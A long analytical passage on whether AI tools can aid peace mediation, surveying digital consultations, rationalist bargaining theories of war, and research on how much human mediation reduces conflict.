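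Almost all the evidence comes from people and organisations describing projects they helped to run, including Konya and colleagues, Wählisch and Kufus, Williams, CMI and Build Up. UN DPPA, the UN department responsible for peacemaking, likewise describes its own AI platform as a way to identify consensus on sensitive matters such as ceasefires, but does not name a ceasefire the platform has affected. These sources often acknowledge what went wrong, and they are useful for establishing what happened but weaker for judging whether the work made a difference.

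In accounts of these consultations, the most common word for their effect is "inform". The dialogue in Yemen informed the UN's strategy, the one in Libya informed other tracks, CMI's findings informed CMI itself, and Build Up held the 2026 consultation to inform the ministers in Berlin. This wording doesn't establish that the consultations changed anything, because an envoy can be informed by a summary without acting on it. Since mediators usually keep their drafts secret, some consultations may have had effects that nobody has published.

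A mediation team could run a better test without much expense. Before seeing the results of a consultation, it could write down what it expected the public to say and what it planned to propose. Afterwards, it could record what it changed, then publish both records once the talks were over. If the predictions were usually right and the proposals stayed the same, the consultation would have added little except perhaps legitimacy.

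In April 2026, CMI, the UN and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) held a webinar with speakers who had worked in Afghanistan, Armenia and Sudan. The main lesson, according to CMI's *New Practical Guidance Note Examines How Digital Tools Can Support Inclusive Peace* (2026), was that digital methods work best alongside face-to-face talks and as part of a political strategy. PRIO's *Can AI make peace mediation more inclusive?* (2026) reports that Kristoffer Lidén, a PRIO researcher, raised concerns about bias, accountability and the growing influence of technology companies.

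In its guidance, CMI also warns that consultations can lead participants to expect more than the talks will deliver. Someone who answers questions on a phone does not see the concessions that negotiators make later, and may reject a settlement that leaves out what the group had agreed. CMI advises organisers to set realistic expectations from the start and to show participants how their answers affected the outcome, which would require organisers to find out whether the answers had any effect.

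## Why do states and armed factions fight when both would gain from a deal?

A mediator can learn what civilians want from a consultation, but the consultation can help to end a war only if it affects the reason the two sides are fighting. That reason is harder to find than it seems. War kills people and destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most theories of war explain why a leader might find war attractive, but not why the leader couldn't get a similar result with smaller losses by negotiating.

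### The deal that should exist

Suppose that states A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, A will win all of it with probability 0.6, and the war will cost each side 0.1. On average, A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If p is A's chance of winning and the two costs are c_A and c_B, the bargaining range is:

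p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A shift in military strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. These deals reflect power and may be very unfair, but B still does better accepting one than fighting.

This result weakens two familiar explanations for war: that no world government stops states from fighting, and that each side expects to gain more than it loses. Both conditions hold in the example, yet each side would do better if they gave A 0.6 and stayed at home.

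The result depends on three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. The two sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They don't enjoy gambling with everything they have, though Hitler may have been an exception. And they can divide the prize. If these assumptions hold, Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is private information, which each side has reason to hide or exaggerate. The other is commitment problems, in which a side would later gain by breaking the deal.

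### Why warnings and reassurances fail

If A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.7 chance, A will want at least 0.5 of the territory and B at least 0.6, so no split can satisfy both. Each estimate may be sensible, because each side has secrets the other lacks. But if they shared those secrets, they should agree on the odds and find a deal, so we still need to explain why they don't share them.

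The two sides can also agree about the odds and still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is reluctant, with a cost of war of 0.3, and a 40 per cent chance that B is resolute, with a cost of 0.1. A makes one demand, which B can accept or resist. If B accepts any deal at least as good as war, the results are:

| A's demand | Reluctant B | Resolute B | A's average result |
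|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | Accepts | Fights | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 |

The larger demand pays better on average, so a rational A makes it and runs a 40 per cent risk of war.

A resolute B would like to warn A, but a reluctant B would give the same warning, because it would gain 0.2 if A believed it. So A learns nothing from the warning. Fearon proved that in a game of this kind, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, statements that B can make without giving anything up change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Such statements can have more effect when the same parties meet often enough in similar disputes to build a reputation.

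Reassurance fails for the same reason, since a government planning an attack has as much reason to sound peaceful as one that isn't. Both kinds of failure occurred in July 1914, after Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, hid how strongly Germany supported Austria and misled Britain by pretending to go along with its proposal for a conference to mediate the dispute. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become much harder for anyone to back down.

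A government can make its words more credible by taking actions that a less resolute government would hesitate to take. It can build weapons, mobilise troops, sign an alliance, support forces abroad, or make a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Many of these actions also make war more likely, as mobilisation did in 1914.

Sometimes a government can't reveal its strength without risking its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon points out that Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced that its chances were even, and that Japan might have ruined its war plan by explaining it.

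A mediator who only carries messages can't solve this problem, however well the messages are phrased, because the parties have the same reason to lie to the mediator as to each other. The mediator needs evidence that does not come from the parties, so inspection and AI-based monitoring matter more here than drafting.

### A war that nobody misunderstands

Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose that A and B divide a prize of 1 in each of four periods. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner takes the whole prize for all the remaining periods. B's chance of winning is 0.6 now, but A is growing stronger, and from the second period B's chance will be only 0.3.

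If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.3.

If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. Three periods then remain. Fighting for them, with a 0.7 chance of winning, would be worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.0 to A, so A will not settle for less. That leaves B at most 1.0 of the remaining 3. Peace therefore gives B at most 2.0 in total, so it attacks.

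An agreement giving B 2.4 and A 1.6 over the four periods would leave both better off than fighting now, which would give A only 1.5. A might sincerely want to sign it. But by the second period A could get 2.0 by fighting, so it would insist on new terms, and B can see this in advance. A joint statement about the waste of war would not solve this problem, even if both sides meant it. Similarly, the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders who endorsed a ceasefire could not guarantee that anyone would keep one.

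Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for such wars. Bargaining breaks down if the growing side's expected return from fighting rises by more than peace would save. In the example, A's return rises by 0.5, from 1.5 to 2.0, while peace saves only the 0.2 that the two sides would spend on a war. B would have no reason to attack if the shift were smaller. If B's chance fell only to 0.5, for instance, A could later secure just 1.4 by fighting, so peace could give B up to 2.6.

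The danger therefore comes from large, fast changes in power. A government that expects a rival's AI programme to produce a decisive military lead within a year or two could find itself in B's position, even if it believes the rival has no plans to attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state can have reason to fight now even if it doesn't fear a future invasion, because the peace it would later have to accept may be bad enough. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing strength partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

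A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a power that gained territory often let its rivals make compensating gains. Such concessions could make a deal hold without an enforcer, and a mediator could suggest them.

### Striking first, giving ground and staying armed

An advantage to attacking first can also create a commitment problem. Suppose that A still wins 60 per cent of the time if both attack together, but 75 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 45 per cent if B does. A will now keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.65 of the territory, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55. Both would rather split the territory than fight, but under any split at least one of them will want to launch a surprise attack. The threat of retaliation won't deter that attack if the victim would be left unable to retaliate.

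Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. Such an advantage more often narrows the bargaining range, which leaves less room for a bluff or a mistake.

The object of a dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939, Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have considered necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war with them. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon showed that a state can keep making concessions without fighting if each one changes the military balance only slightly. Conceding gradually is harder when the land is a mountain pass or a river crossing, because even a small piece can change the balance a lot. Powell adds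 that the shift in power may have to be quite large to cause war. A mediator might therefore look for a way to divide the concession into smaller steps, or to keep both armies out of the pass.

Powell also describes a commitment problem that doesn't require any shift in power. Two states may be able to deter each other only by spending heavily on weapons indefinitely. If weapons absorb 25 per cent of their combined resources each year, a war would destroy 20 per cent, and both states care enough about the future, at least one of them will prefer to fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might eventually "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. An arms agreement that both sides could verify would reduce this pressure.

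### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause war, but he doubts that many disputes are really indivisible. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne, and a holy site may lose its meaning if it is divided. Governments can still offer money or concessions on other issues, or take turns. In 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts between families.

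Powell takes the lottery idea further by pointing out that war is already a lottery, and a very destructive one. If A and B disputed a shrine that neither would divide, they could draw lots with a 60 per cent chance for A. Their expected results would be 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. So even when the prize is indivisible, there is a deal that both prefer to fighting. But the loser could refuse to hand over the shrine, so Powell treats indivisibility as another commitment problem.

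Other scholars give the nature of the stakes more weight. Powell cites Ron Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible. He also cites Stacie Goddard, who argues that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how leaders justify their claims while bargaining. If Goddard is right, leaders who have told their public that a city is theirs alone may need a new way to describe it before they can share it. A common-ground exercise could help to find one, though it would not make anyone honour the agreement.

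### Leaders, ideals and mistakes

The explanations so far assume that each state acts like a single careful person. In *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, an essay for the Modern War Institute, Christopher Blattman of the University of Chicago adds three causes that come from leaders and their societies. *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) lists all five causes as unchecked interests, intangible incentives, uncertainty, commitment problems and misperceptions.

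Unchecked interests are those of leaders who can start a war without suffering much from it. Even in democracies, what politicians personally stand to lose seems to matter. In an interview with Thought Economics, Blattman describes a study of 150 years of votes in the US Congress. Members with sons aged 18 to 24 tended to oppose conscription, while those with daughters instead, or no children, were more willing to vote for war.

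Powell shows how a leader's hold on power can prevent a deal that would benefit the whole country. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Its leader keeps whatever the country gets, but only while in office. The leader has a 50 per cent chance of staying in office after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. B would concede at most 0.68 of the prize to avoid war, and this is worth 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34 to the leader. War is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.43, so the leader fights. The leader's domestic rivals would gain by promising the leader a comfortable future in return for peace, but they cannot make the promise believable.

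Intangible incentives such as glory, revenge, religious duty and freedom can motivate defenders as well as aggressors. Blattman notes that Ukrainians refused to accept serious restrictions on their sovereignty in 2022, although they at first seemed much weaker than Russia. A mediator who assumed they refused because they had misjudged their odds would have misunderstood them.

Misperceptions are mistakes about the costs of war, the chance of victory or the other side. In an interview with E-International Relations, Blattman credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with this idea. Jervis also wrote about how arming can make states more afraid of each other. One state buys weapons to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and does the same, and each may take the other's caution for aggression. In the bargaining theory, uncertain leaders make the best use of the evidence they have, whereas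 a leader who misperceives may ignore good evidence. Blattman writes that Vladimir Putin and his advisers grossly underestimated the difficulty of invading Ukraine, in a system where people were unwilling to give him bad news.

Fearon offered some evidence that this kind of error is common. Perfectly rational leaders would respond to an enemy's refusal to back down by wondering whether the enemy was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which leaders revised their estimate of military strength this way during a crisis, although they often revised their view of an enemy's resolve. He concluded that limited reasoning may explain disagreements about strength better than private information does.

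That is encouraging for AI advisers and mediators, because evidence can correct an honest mistake more easily than it can expose a bluff. But the evidence still has to reach a leader whose staff are afraid to deliver it.

### Why civil wars are harder to settle

Two states can keep their armies after signing a peace treaty, but the parties to a civil war usually can't, because a reunited country needs a single army. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this is why so few civil wars end in a settlement. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars.

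Civil war enemies do talk, and they often agree on the main issues. Of the 41 civil wars in Walter's study, 17 had serious formal negotiations, and 94 per cent of those produced at least a draft ceasefire. But only eight of the 17 ended in a settlement that lasted five years. Peace treaties in Vietnam, Laos, Chad and several other countries broke down within a year.

The rebels face much the same problem as B in the four-period example, except that the treaty itself causes their loss of power. Once they have handed in their weapons, they can neither defend themselves nor punish the government for breaking its promises. The government faces a similar danger if it has to merge its forces with theirs. Disarming in small, matched steps only postpones the problem, because each side eventually reaches a point where it can no longer defend itself. Walter writes that even a plan that was 95 per cent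 safe might not be safe enough, since failure could mean annihilation.

An outside power can change this by promising to protect whoever disarms. Sudan's Anya Nya rebels delayed signing the Addis Ababa agreement until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety. Walter reports that negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed when none did. For the guarantee to be credible, the outsider needs its own interest in keeping it, enough force to punish violations, and a way to show that it will stay. In a later book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter adds that the parties also need guaranteed shares of power in the first postwar government.

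The unbroken record of success for guaranteed settlements comes from a small number of wars, and outsiders may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look promising. Walter's definitions may also have inflated the record, because a very large foreign force counted as a guarantee if it brought peace. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, a response to Walter, questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary at all. Walter also accepts that no guarantee will help if the parties would rather keep fighting. Even so, the collapse of signed treaties is hard to explain if the main obstacle was finding words both sides could accept.

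### How much each cause matters

Private information should matter less as a war continues, because battles reveal who is strong and who is willing to suffer. After a few years, fighters usually know their enemy well. Yet many civil wars last far too long for private information to be the whole explanation. Powell cites Fearon's figures showing that, of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

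Powell also argues that better information sometimes leads to war. During the 1930s, British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. By August 1939, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, saw no way to accommodate him. Britain went to war after learning more about its enemy, the opposite of what a simple theory of misunderstanding would predict. Hitler's uncertainty about Britain may have affected when the war began. But he attacked Britain in the summer of 1940 because it was standing firm, so Powell doubts that full information would have kept the peace for long.

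The most worrying evidence on this subject comes from Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013). Most wars between states are fairly small, and half have lasted about four months or less. The 10 per cent that were both long and intense account for 86 per cent of all battle deaths over the past two centuries. Weisiger argues that these wars tend to come from commitment problems. Wars that start from overconfidence usually end sooner because the fighting proves someone wrong, and a leader who starts a war for private reasons will struggle to sustain a long and bloody one.

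If so, talking is least likely to prevent the wars that could become catastrophic. Weisiger's classification requires judgments about motives, and knowing that a war was terrible may make it easier to see a commitment problem behind it. But *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) offers supporting evidence from laboratory experiments that isolated the two rationalist causes. A commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. The players were not leaders deciding whether to go to war, but their choices show that people will fight because of a commitment problem even when the experimenter has removed the other causes.

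In Weisiger's account of the wars that became fights to the death, the first attacker often believed that its target would later attack or make intolerable demands. Weisiger finds that this belief was often understandable but wrong. The victim then decided that the attacker was aggressive by nature and that no treaty with it could last. A trusted source of information about each side's intentions might have helped before the first attack, even though the state that felt threatened thought it faced a pure commitment problem.

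Scholars disagree about how far these causes explain any particular war. Fearon thinks fear of a rival's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but doubts that it alone caused the war. Blattman warns against studying only the wars that happened. The same European leaders had survived several crises in the 15 years before 1914, and hatred, poverty and incompetent leadership are common in countries that stay at peace.

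### Objections to treating war as bargaining

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, makes a similar point against the bargaining theory. States nearly always have secrets and can nearly always break promises, but they rarely fight. Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example where A demands 0.9, the risk of war is 40 per cent, but A makes the same demand whether or not war follows. Fearon had accepted that constant features of world politics can't explain why one dispute turns violent and another doesn't. He thought the theory should show how things that vary, such as the speed of a power shift, make war more or less likely. This also means that one peaceful outcome can't prove that a mediator prevented a war, so human mediators have to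 be judged on many disputes.

Others may object that people do not experience war as a negotiation over shares. Someone fighting for national survival may find the 0.5 to 0.7 range insulting. The theory can include such feelings, because its cost of war depends on how much each side cares about the stakes. If resisting A were so valuable to B that B's cost became −0.2, B would accept no split giving A more than 0.4. A would still accept no less than 0.5, so no split would satisfy both. But if any motive can be counted as a cost, the theory risks explaining any war after the fact. Its numbers are most useful for testing whether a proposed remedy would work if the stated cause were the real one.

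### What each remedy could do

The table applies that test to three kinds of help. Its entries are deductions from the theory and cases above, and they assume an enforcer strong enough and willing to act.

| Cause of war | A better-worded shared statement | A better-informed mediator | An enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information and bluffing | Very little, because a bluffer can endorse it too | Can narrow the disagreement with evidence that does not come from the parties | Can punish a lie that inspectors expose, but can't measure resolve |
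| A rapid shift in power | Almost nothing, since both sides may already agree that war is wasteful | Can suggest a slower shift, or a transfer of strength to the declining side | Can hold the rising side to its promises |
| An advantage in striking first | Can set out rules for a crisis, which either side may break | Can correct false alarms and propose pulling weapons back | Can protect the victim or punish the attacker |
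| Territory that brings military power | Can record a promise not to exploit it | Can look for smaller concessions or a demilitarised zone | Can keep both armies out |
| The cost of staying armed | Can express a shared wish to spend less | Can work out matching cuts and ways to check them | Can deter cheating, so that both sides need fewer weapons |
| Stakes that seem indivisible | Can help if the problem lies in how leaders describe their claims | Can find side payments, shared use or a fair lottery | Can make the loser accept the result |
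| Leaders who escape the costs | Can show that the public wants peace, if the leader has to care | Can look for terms that the leader could survive politically | Can make war costly for the leader, or guarantee a safe exit |
| Ideals worth fighting for | Can offer recognition or respect without giving up territory | Can learn which demands are sacred and which are open to trade | Can deter an attack, but leaves the motive in place |
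| Misperception | Can correct a false picture of what the other side wants | Can challenge bad estimates, if leaders will listen | Can keep the armies apart while tempers cool |
| Disarmament after a civil war | Can settle the political terms, but protects nobody | Can plan the steps, but can't make the last one safe | Can protect each side while it gives up its weapons |

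## How much does human mediation reduce war?

An AI mediator would have to improve on human mediators, whose effect on war is hard to measure. Governments and armed groups that accept a mediator seem to reach agreements more often than those that don't. There is much less evidence that the agreements last, and nobody knows how many wars mediation has prevented. The effect of mediation is hard to measure partly because it is unclear what mediators contribute besides good wording.

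### What the Americans supplied at Camp David

Researchers usually distinguish three styles of mediation. In facilitation, the mediator carries messages and helps the parties understand each other. In formulation, the mediator also proposes terms. In manipulation, which need not involve deceit, the mediator adds rewards, threats or guarantees to change what the parties stand to gain or lose.

President Carter used all three in September 1978, when he spent 13 days at Camp David with Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin and Egyptian president Anwar Sadat. The two leaders got on so badly that Carter soon kept them apart and carried proposals between them. His team wrote a single text, asked each side what was wrong with it, and revised it through 23 drafts. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967. Egypt wanted its land back, while Israel mainly wanted to keep Egyptian tanks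 away from its border, so the deal returned all of Sinai to Egypt and kept most of the Egyptian army out of it.

A language model could now write 23 drafts in a few minutes, and software that searches for trades might well have found that one. But the United States also promised to build two air bases in the Negev desert to replace those Israel would give up. The US approved about $4.8 billion in aid to Israel and Egypt, mostly as loans, and guaranteed Israel's oil supply. When the UN Security Council did not provide a peacekeeping force, the Americans organised a multinational one, which still operates. Israel was giving up land that it could recover only by war, and these measures made Egypt's promises safer to rely on.

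The peace treaty that Egypt and Israel signed in March 1979 has held. The leaders also agreed on a text about Palestinian self-government, but it had no comparable backing and achieved little. Carter thought Begin had promised to stop building settlements until the self-government talks ended, while Begin said he had promised to stop for only three months.

One case can't show which factor mattered most. Sadat had already turned away from the Soviet Union and had flown to Jerusalem in 1977 to propose peace, so he may have been unusually ready to settle.

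### Who would believe a mediator?

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri, the head of the Argentine junta, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Britain went to war, as Haig had warned. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) contrasts Haig's warning with one that worked. In June 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where the Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

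Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have given the same warning even if it were false. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so it had no reason to frighten Milosevic into an unnecessary concession. (Kydd notes that another scholar doubts whether the invasion threat mattered.)

A neutral mediator has the same difficulty as Haig. In the earlier example of a bluff, A could demand 0.7 of a territory, which B would always accept, or 0.9, which a resolute B would resist by force. Suppose a mediator has evidence that B is only 20 per cent likely to be resolute. If the mediator tells A this, A will demand 0.9 and can expect 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, with a 20 per cent risk of war. A mediator who cares only about peace would rather say that B is sure to fight. If A believed this, it would demand 0.7 and there would be no war. But A knows the mediator has this incentive,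 so it will ignore the warning even when it is true.

A mediator who shares A's interests would tell the truth, because 0.82 is better than 0.7. A therefore has reason to listen when that mediator says B will fight. But the bias must not be too strong, because a mediator who wanted territory for A even more than A did might hide B's resolve and encourage A to take a foolish risk.

Such mediators are rare because they need to favour one side and know a lot about the other. Haig's long association with the British helped him understand them, but it also made him useless to Argentina. Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that states challenging the status quo did worse when they were allied to the mediator. This fits the prediction that biased mediators extract concessions from the side they favour, although powerful mediators may simply have bullied their allies.

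In Kydd's model, the mediator has independent information. The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, also writing in 2003, doubted that a mediator without such information could add much. Kydd agrees that communicating through a mediator does not by itself stop the two sides from bluffing.

An AI mediator could have an extreme version of the credibility problem Kydd describes. If its developers had trained it to produce as many agreements as possible, the side being warned would have good reason to dismiss its warnings, as Galtieri dismissed the ones he received. Developers could instead train it to report evidence honestly even when this makes a deal less likely, but that side would need some way to check that they had done so.

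### A mediator who hides what it knows

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) proved in *Mediation and Peace* that, in their model, a mediator who knows only what the parties disclose can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator with the power to impose a settlement. The mediator does this by controlling what each side learns about the other.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) gives a numerical example. Two sides dispute a prize worth 100. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. A war would destroy 30 of the prize. A strong side would take the remaining 70 from a weak one, while equally matched sides would expect 35 each. Against an unknown opponent, a strong side can therefore expect 52.5 from fighting, so it will refuse an even split, which would give it only 50.

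The mediator asks each side in private whether it is strong or weak, then follows a rule that both sides know:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong side five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise walks out, which leads to war |

If everyone expects the others to be honest and to accept the proposals, the rule works as follows:

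1. A weak side has nothing to gain by lying. If it tells the truth, it gets 50 against a weak opponent and 37.5 on average against a strong one, which makes 43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it gets 62.5 against a weak opponent but only 25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator walks out and it loses the war. That also makes 43.75.
2. A strong side accepts 70 because it could not win more by fighting.
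3. A strong side also accepts 50, because it can't tell whom it is facing. For every seven times it receives this offer, its opponent is weak three times and strong four times. Fighting would bring 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, which is no better.
4. War happens only if both sides are strong and the mediator walks out. The chance of this is 1/4 × 1/2, or one in eight, so peace prevails 87.5 per cent of the time.

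An arbitrator would award a strong side 62.5 against a weak one. A mediator can't openly propose 62.5, because the strong side would infer that its opponent was weak and fight for 70. The mediator instead sometimes proposes 70 and sometimes 50, which gives the strong side 62.5 on average without revealing that its opponent is weak.

A mediator's advantage over direct talks is fairly small. According to Hörner and colleagues' formulas, the best direct talks in this example would keep the peace 80 per cent of the time, if the two sides could use a public lottery to decide whether talks continued. If each side had only a one-in-three chance of being strong, the mediator would have no advantage, and both methods would keep the peace about 78 per cent of the time.

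The result also depends on demanding conditions. The mediator must keep each report secret, and the sides must not learn the truth from spies. The secrets must concern military strength, since another study found that a mediator adds nothing when each side's secret is how much it would suffer in a war. The mediator must also sometimes abandon talks between two strong sides that would both have accepted a 50–50 split. Without that threat, weak sides would pretend to be strong, and Hörner and colleagues conclude that the mediator might do no better than direct talks. Kydd doubts that a real mediator who wanted peace would let such a war happen.

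Software could meet this last condition more easily than a person, since it can follow a published rule in situations where a person might back down. But its owner might overrule it on the eve of a war, and the two governments could turn to a human mediator if the software withdrew. If they expect this, the threat to withdraw will have little effect. Secrecy depends on who can read the software's records, and no mediator can stop the parties from spying on each other.

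### The rule in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the rule with a computer as the mediator. The 144 participants, mostly students, saw the rule on a screen, so they knew when the computer would end the mediation. Weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57 per cent of the time, but only 31 per cent when they messaged their opponents directly. This is good evidence that people will tell a confidential machine things they hide from a rival.

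However, peace was no more common with the computer mediator than with direct talks. Players avoided conflict in 55 per cent of disputes with the mediator and 57 per cent with direct talks. When only a third of players were strong, the figures were 46 and 49 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Many weak players still lied, so the computer ended mediation more often than it would have with honest players. Strong players who had reported truthfully also rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals. They had some reason to, because the rule makes accepting worth exactly as much to them as fighting, and if just 5 per cent of weak players claim to be strong, fighting becomes worth slightly more. If all strong players then refuse even splits, peace holds under the rule only about 56 per cent of the time, even among honest players.

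A more cautious designer could use a rule that hides nothing and always proposes 70–30 when a strong side faces a weak one. Casella and colleagues calculate that this rule would in theory keep the peace 80 per cent of the time, and that it would not break down over a few lies. But 80 per cent is no more than direct talks could achieve at best.

In another part of the experiment, participants took turns as the mediator, and peace was less common, at 50 and 40 per cent. These mediators were untrained and could not commit to a rule, so we can infer little from the comparison about professional mediators.

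### What the records of real crises show

The main source of statistics is the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of confrontations between states. Hörner and colleagues cite its figures, which show that mediators took part in 30 per cent of crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those from 1990 onwards. In *Mediating International Crises* (2003), Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues found that mediated crises ended in compromise more often than unmediated ones. They also ran simulated crises with human subjects to compare styles of mediation.

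*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) compares facilitation, formulation and manipulation using the records for 1918 to 2001. Mediators who used manipulation were the most effective at securing formal agreements and calming crises, but facilitation did most to keep tension lower afterwards. Beardsley and colleagues therefore recommend a balance of styles. The result for facilitation is somewhat encouraging for AI, which can help people communicate but has no aid or troops of its own.

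Kydd cites Walter's finding that governments and rebels in civil wars were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully when they had a mediator. Walter's work on failed peace treaties shows that a successful bargain does not guarantee peace.

*Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley, 2008) examined the later course of crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediation helped the parties reach a settlement in the short run, but that settlement could be less durable than one they would have reached alone. The incentives a mediator provides are artificial, and they weaken as the mediator's attention shifts and the parties' demands change.

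Suppose that A can expect 0.5 of a territory from war, and a mediator persuades it to accept 0.45 by adding aid worth 0.1. A is better off at peace while the aid continues. If the mediator's voters tire of paying and the aid ends, A is left with only 0.45 and has a reason to fight for 0.5. Carter's diplomacy is among the cases in Beardsley's book *The mediation dilemma*. The peace that Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel may have lasted partly because the Americans kept paying.

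Later research is divided. PRIO's *When do we see international mediation, and what are the impacts?* reported in 2015 that mediation makes a short-term settlement more likely, but found no evidence of a positive long-term effect. Isak Svensson of Uppsala University, writing in Deely's *Peace Mediation in an Era of Normative and Institutional Collapse* (2026), cites studies in which some kinds of mediation shortened wars, reduced their intensity or led to a more durable peace.

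### Which conflicts get a mediator

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because nobody assigns mediators to wars at random. If mediators go mainly to the worst conflicts, they will look less useful than they are. If they wait until the parties are ready to settle, they will get credit for agreements that would have happened anyway.

Imagine 100 hard crises and 100 easy ones. Without a mediator, 20 per cent of the hard crises and 70 per cent of the easy ones end in a settlement. A mediator raises each figure by ten points. If mediators attend half of the 200 crises, the results depend heavily on which half:

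| Crises that mediators attend | Settled with a mediator | Settled without one | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hard, 20 easy | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −20 points |
| 20 hard, 80 easy | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | +40 points |

Researchers can adjust for the number of deaths or the balance of forces, but they can't easily measure a leader's private willingness to compromise, which also affects whether the leader accepts a mediator. Svensson writes that mediation often depends on a "hurting stalemate", in which neither side can win and both find it too painful to continue. Parties in that position might have reached a deal without help.

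The evidence for mediation is better in family disputes than in wars. The economist Fanning cites a study of child custody disputes in which 28 per cent of the control group settled out of court. Mediation raised that rate and halved the time parents needed to reach agreement. No one can run such a trial on wars, and parents, unlike warring parties, have a court to enforce their agreements.

Governments and rebels also accept mediation for reasons other than wanting a deal. They may want to please an ally, look reasonable to their own public, blame the enemy when talks fail, or gain time. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning today but would have a 70 per cent chance after rearming for six months, a truce for talks raises its expected gain from war by 0.1 of the territory, even if it never means to sign anything. Bethmann Hollweg's pretence of supporting a peace conference in 1914 was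 a similar deception.

Stalling distorts the statistics in both directions. If the talks collapse, the case counts as a failure of mediation, although no mediator could have succeeded. If the stalling side signs a ceasefire and breaks it once it has rearmed, the case looks like a short-term success followed by a relapse. Some of the fragility that Beardsley found may therefore come from the parties' intentions rather than anything the mediator did.

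### Has mediation become rarer or less effective?

*The Surprising Decline of International Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (Lundgren and Svensson, 2020) reports that mediation in armed conflicts has become less common. *Mediating complex crises* (Beardsley, Quinn and Wilkenfeld, 2019) also found a decline in crisis mediation, although mediation was more likely in crises that involved many actors and a mix of states and armed groups.

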